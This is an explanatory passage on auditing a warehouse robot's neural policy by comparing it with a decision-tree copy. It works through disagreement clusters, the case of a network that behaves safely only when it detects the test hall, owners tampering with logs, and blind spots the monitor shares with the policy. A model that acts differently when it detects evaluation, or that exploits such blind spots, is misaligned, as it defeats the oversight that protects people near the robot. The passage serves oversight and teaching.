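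As in the original audit, the copy is most useful for detecting misconduct that no known rule covers. Suppose the auditor has no rule about lift doors. In the test hall, the network always slowed down beside an open lift, and the copy learned to do the same. The two disagreed in 1% of states there, and the disagreements were spread evenly over all situations. In the warehouse, the robot makes ten decisions per second, or 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, and 1% of them occur beside an open lift. The network now drives fast in a fifth of those.

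| Situation | Decisions per shift | Disagreements at the hall's rate | Disagreements in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside an open lift | 2,880 | 29 | 599 (21%) |
| Everywhere else | 285,120 | 2,851 | 2,851 (1%) |
| Total | 288,000 | 2,880 | 3,450 (1.2%) |

The overall disagreement rate rises only from 1% to 1.2%, which an owner could easily attribute to a warehouse being messier than a test hall. But beside the lifts, the rate is about 21 times as high as expected. The auditor should therefore look for clusters of disagreement, for example by training a second tree to predict where the policy and the first tree disagree.

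The 599 disagreements are not independent. If passing a lift takes five seconds, the shift contains about 58 passes, and the robot drove fast in about 12 of them. Those 12 passes are still strong evidence. If the true rate of fast passes were 1% and the passes were independent, the chance of seeing 12 or more would be less than one in a billion.

A cluster shows that something has changed, but not why. The copy may be wrong in situations that the hall didn't include, or the network may be responding sensibly to a reading that the tree doesn't use. To find out, the auditor can take logged states from the cluster and change one suspected cue at a time. If adding the hall's floor markings to the readings makes the network slow down beside a lift, a test detector becomes a much more likely explanation than a flaw in the copy.

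The evidence for continued comparison is mostly indirect. Luck and colleagues conclude that auditors need a continuous supply of fresh data, but only two of the nine schemes they reviewed keep checking a model during deployment. The auditor also needs proofs or independent recordings to ensure that the owner hasn't removed disagreements from the log. And the comparison detects misconduct only after it happens, for example after the robot has driven fast past a lift.

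The comparison also fails wherever the copy has the same fault as the policy. If the tree and the network both learned to slow down for yellow vests instead of for people, both would choose to drive fast past staff in grey, and the log would show no disagreement.
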